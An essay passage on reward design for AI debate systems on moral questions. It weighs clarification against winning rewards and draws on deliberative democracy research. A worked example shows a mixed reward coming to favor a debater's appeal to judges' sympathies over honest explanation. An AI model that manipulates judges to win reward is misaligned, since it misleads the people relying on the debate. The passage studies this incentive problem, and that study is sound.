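Dryzek and Niemeyer draw further tests for values from other theorists, such as whether a value requires subordinating other people. That test would exclude the claim that poor people's health matters less. But the full list is so strict that, by their own count, the Colorado agreement failed four of the seven tests, including the one against denying other people's identity. They still think the agreement was valuable.

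A clarification reward therefore still needs some verdicts, because someone has to decide which views the debaters must present sympathetically, and that decision is partly moral. The designer can reduce this problem by having debaters explain views without endorsing them. Carla may need to predict what a bigot would say about a payment scheme, but nobody has to tell her that the bigot's reasons are good.

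### Three uses for clarification

A developer could reward only clarification, which suits a system that only explains disputes and leaves decisions to its readers. The developer wouldn't need to take a position on whether moral truths exist, but a moral realist will object that if there is a right answer about kidney sales, this reward doesn't train the system to look for it. The complaint about training also applies in full, so any system that has to act would need to learn how to act from something other than this reward.

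A mixed reward gives weight w to winning and 1 − w to clarification. Suppose a debater can either explain Ana's crux properly, with a 0.4 chance of winning and a clarification score of 0.8, or appeal to the judge's sympathies, with a 0.7 chance of winning and a clarification score of 0.3. The expected reward is 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) for explaining and 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) for the appeal. The reward for explaining is higher only if w is below 0.625.

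That limit falls as the debater becomes more persuasive. If the appeal started winning 90% of the time, the limit would be 0.5, so a weight of 0.6 that worked early in training would later reward the appeal. It seems safer to reward winning only on empirical cruxes, where a judge can check sources, and to reward clarification on the rest. This depends on sorting the cruxes correctly, which isn't always possible.

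Rewarding debaters for winning on the moral question itself treats the judges' verdicts as a guide to the better answer. A moral realist would need a reason to think that judges who hear both sides tend towards the truth. Someone who doubts that moral truths exist could say that the system is learning what these judges prefer after reflection. Either way, whoever picks the judges strongly influences what the system learns.

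The third use is to clarify the disagreement first and decide separately. *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy* (Perote-Peña and Piggins, 2013) gives a mathematical model of a process in which people debate until they stop revising their judgments, and a fixed rule then combines those judgments into a decision. Dryzek argues that meta-consensus makes collective decisions easier "no matter how decisions get made". AI debaters could help Ana, Ben and Dina see what they disagree about, and the voters or their representatives would then decide. People only have to accept the vote as a fair way to settle what the law will be, even if they don't believe it reveals a moral truth.

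This use has the most evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from people deliberating without AI debaters. It also partly answers the complaint about training, because developers could train a separate system on the decisions people reach after a clarifying debate. That would teach the system what those people accept, but not whether they are right.

It may also help to keep the two stages well apart. Niemeyer and colleagues found that on complex issues, DRI tended to be lower in forums with more direct influence over policy, perhaps because participants were trying to get their way. The difference was statistically clear only between the most and least influential forums. If the same thing happens with AI debates, Ana and Ben should explore their disagreement before anyone counts their votes, and the organisers should let them add to the ballot any options the debaters left out.
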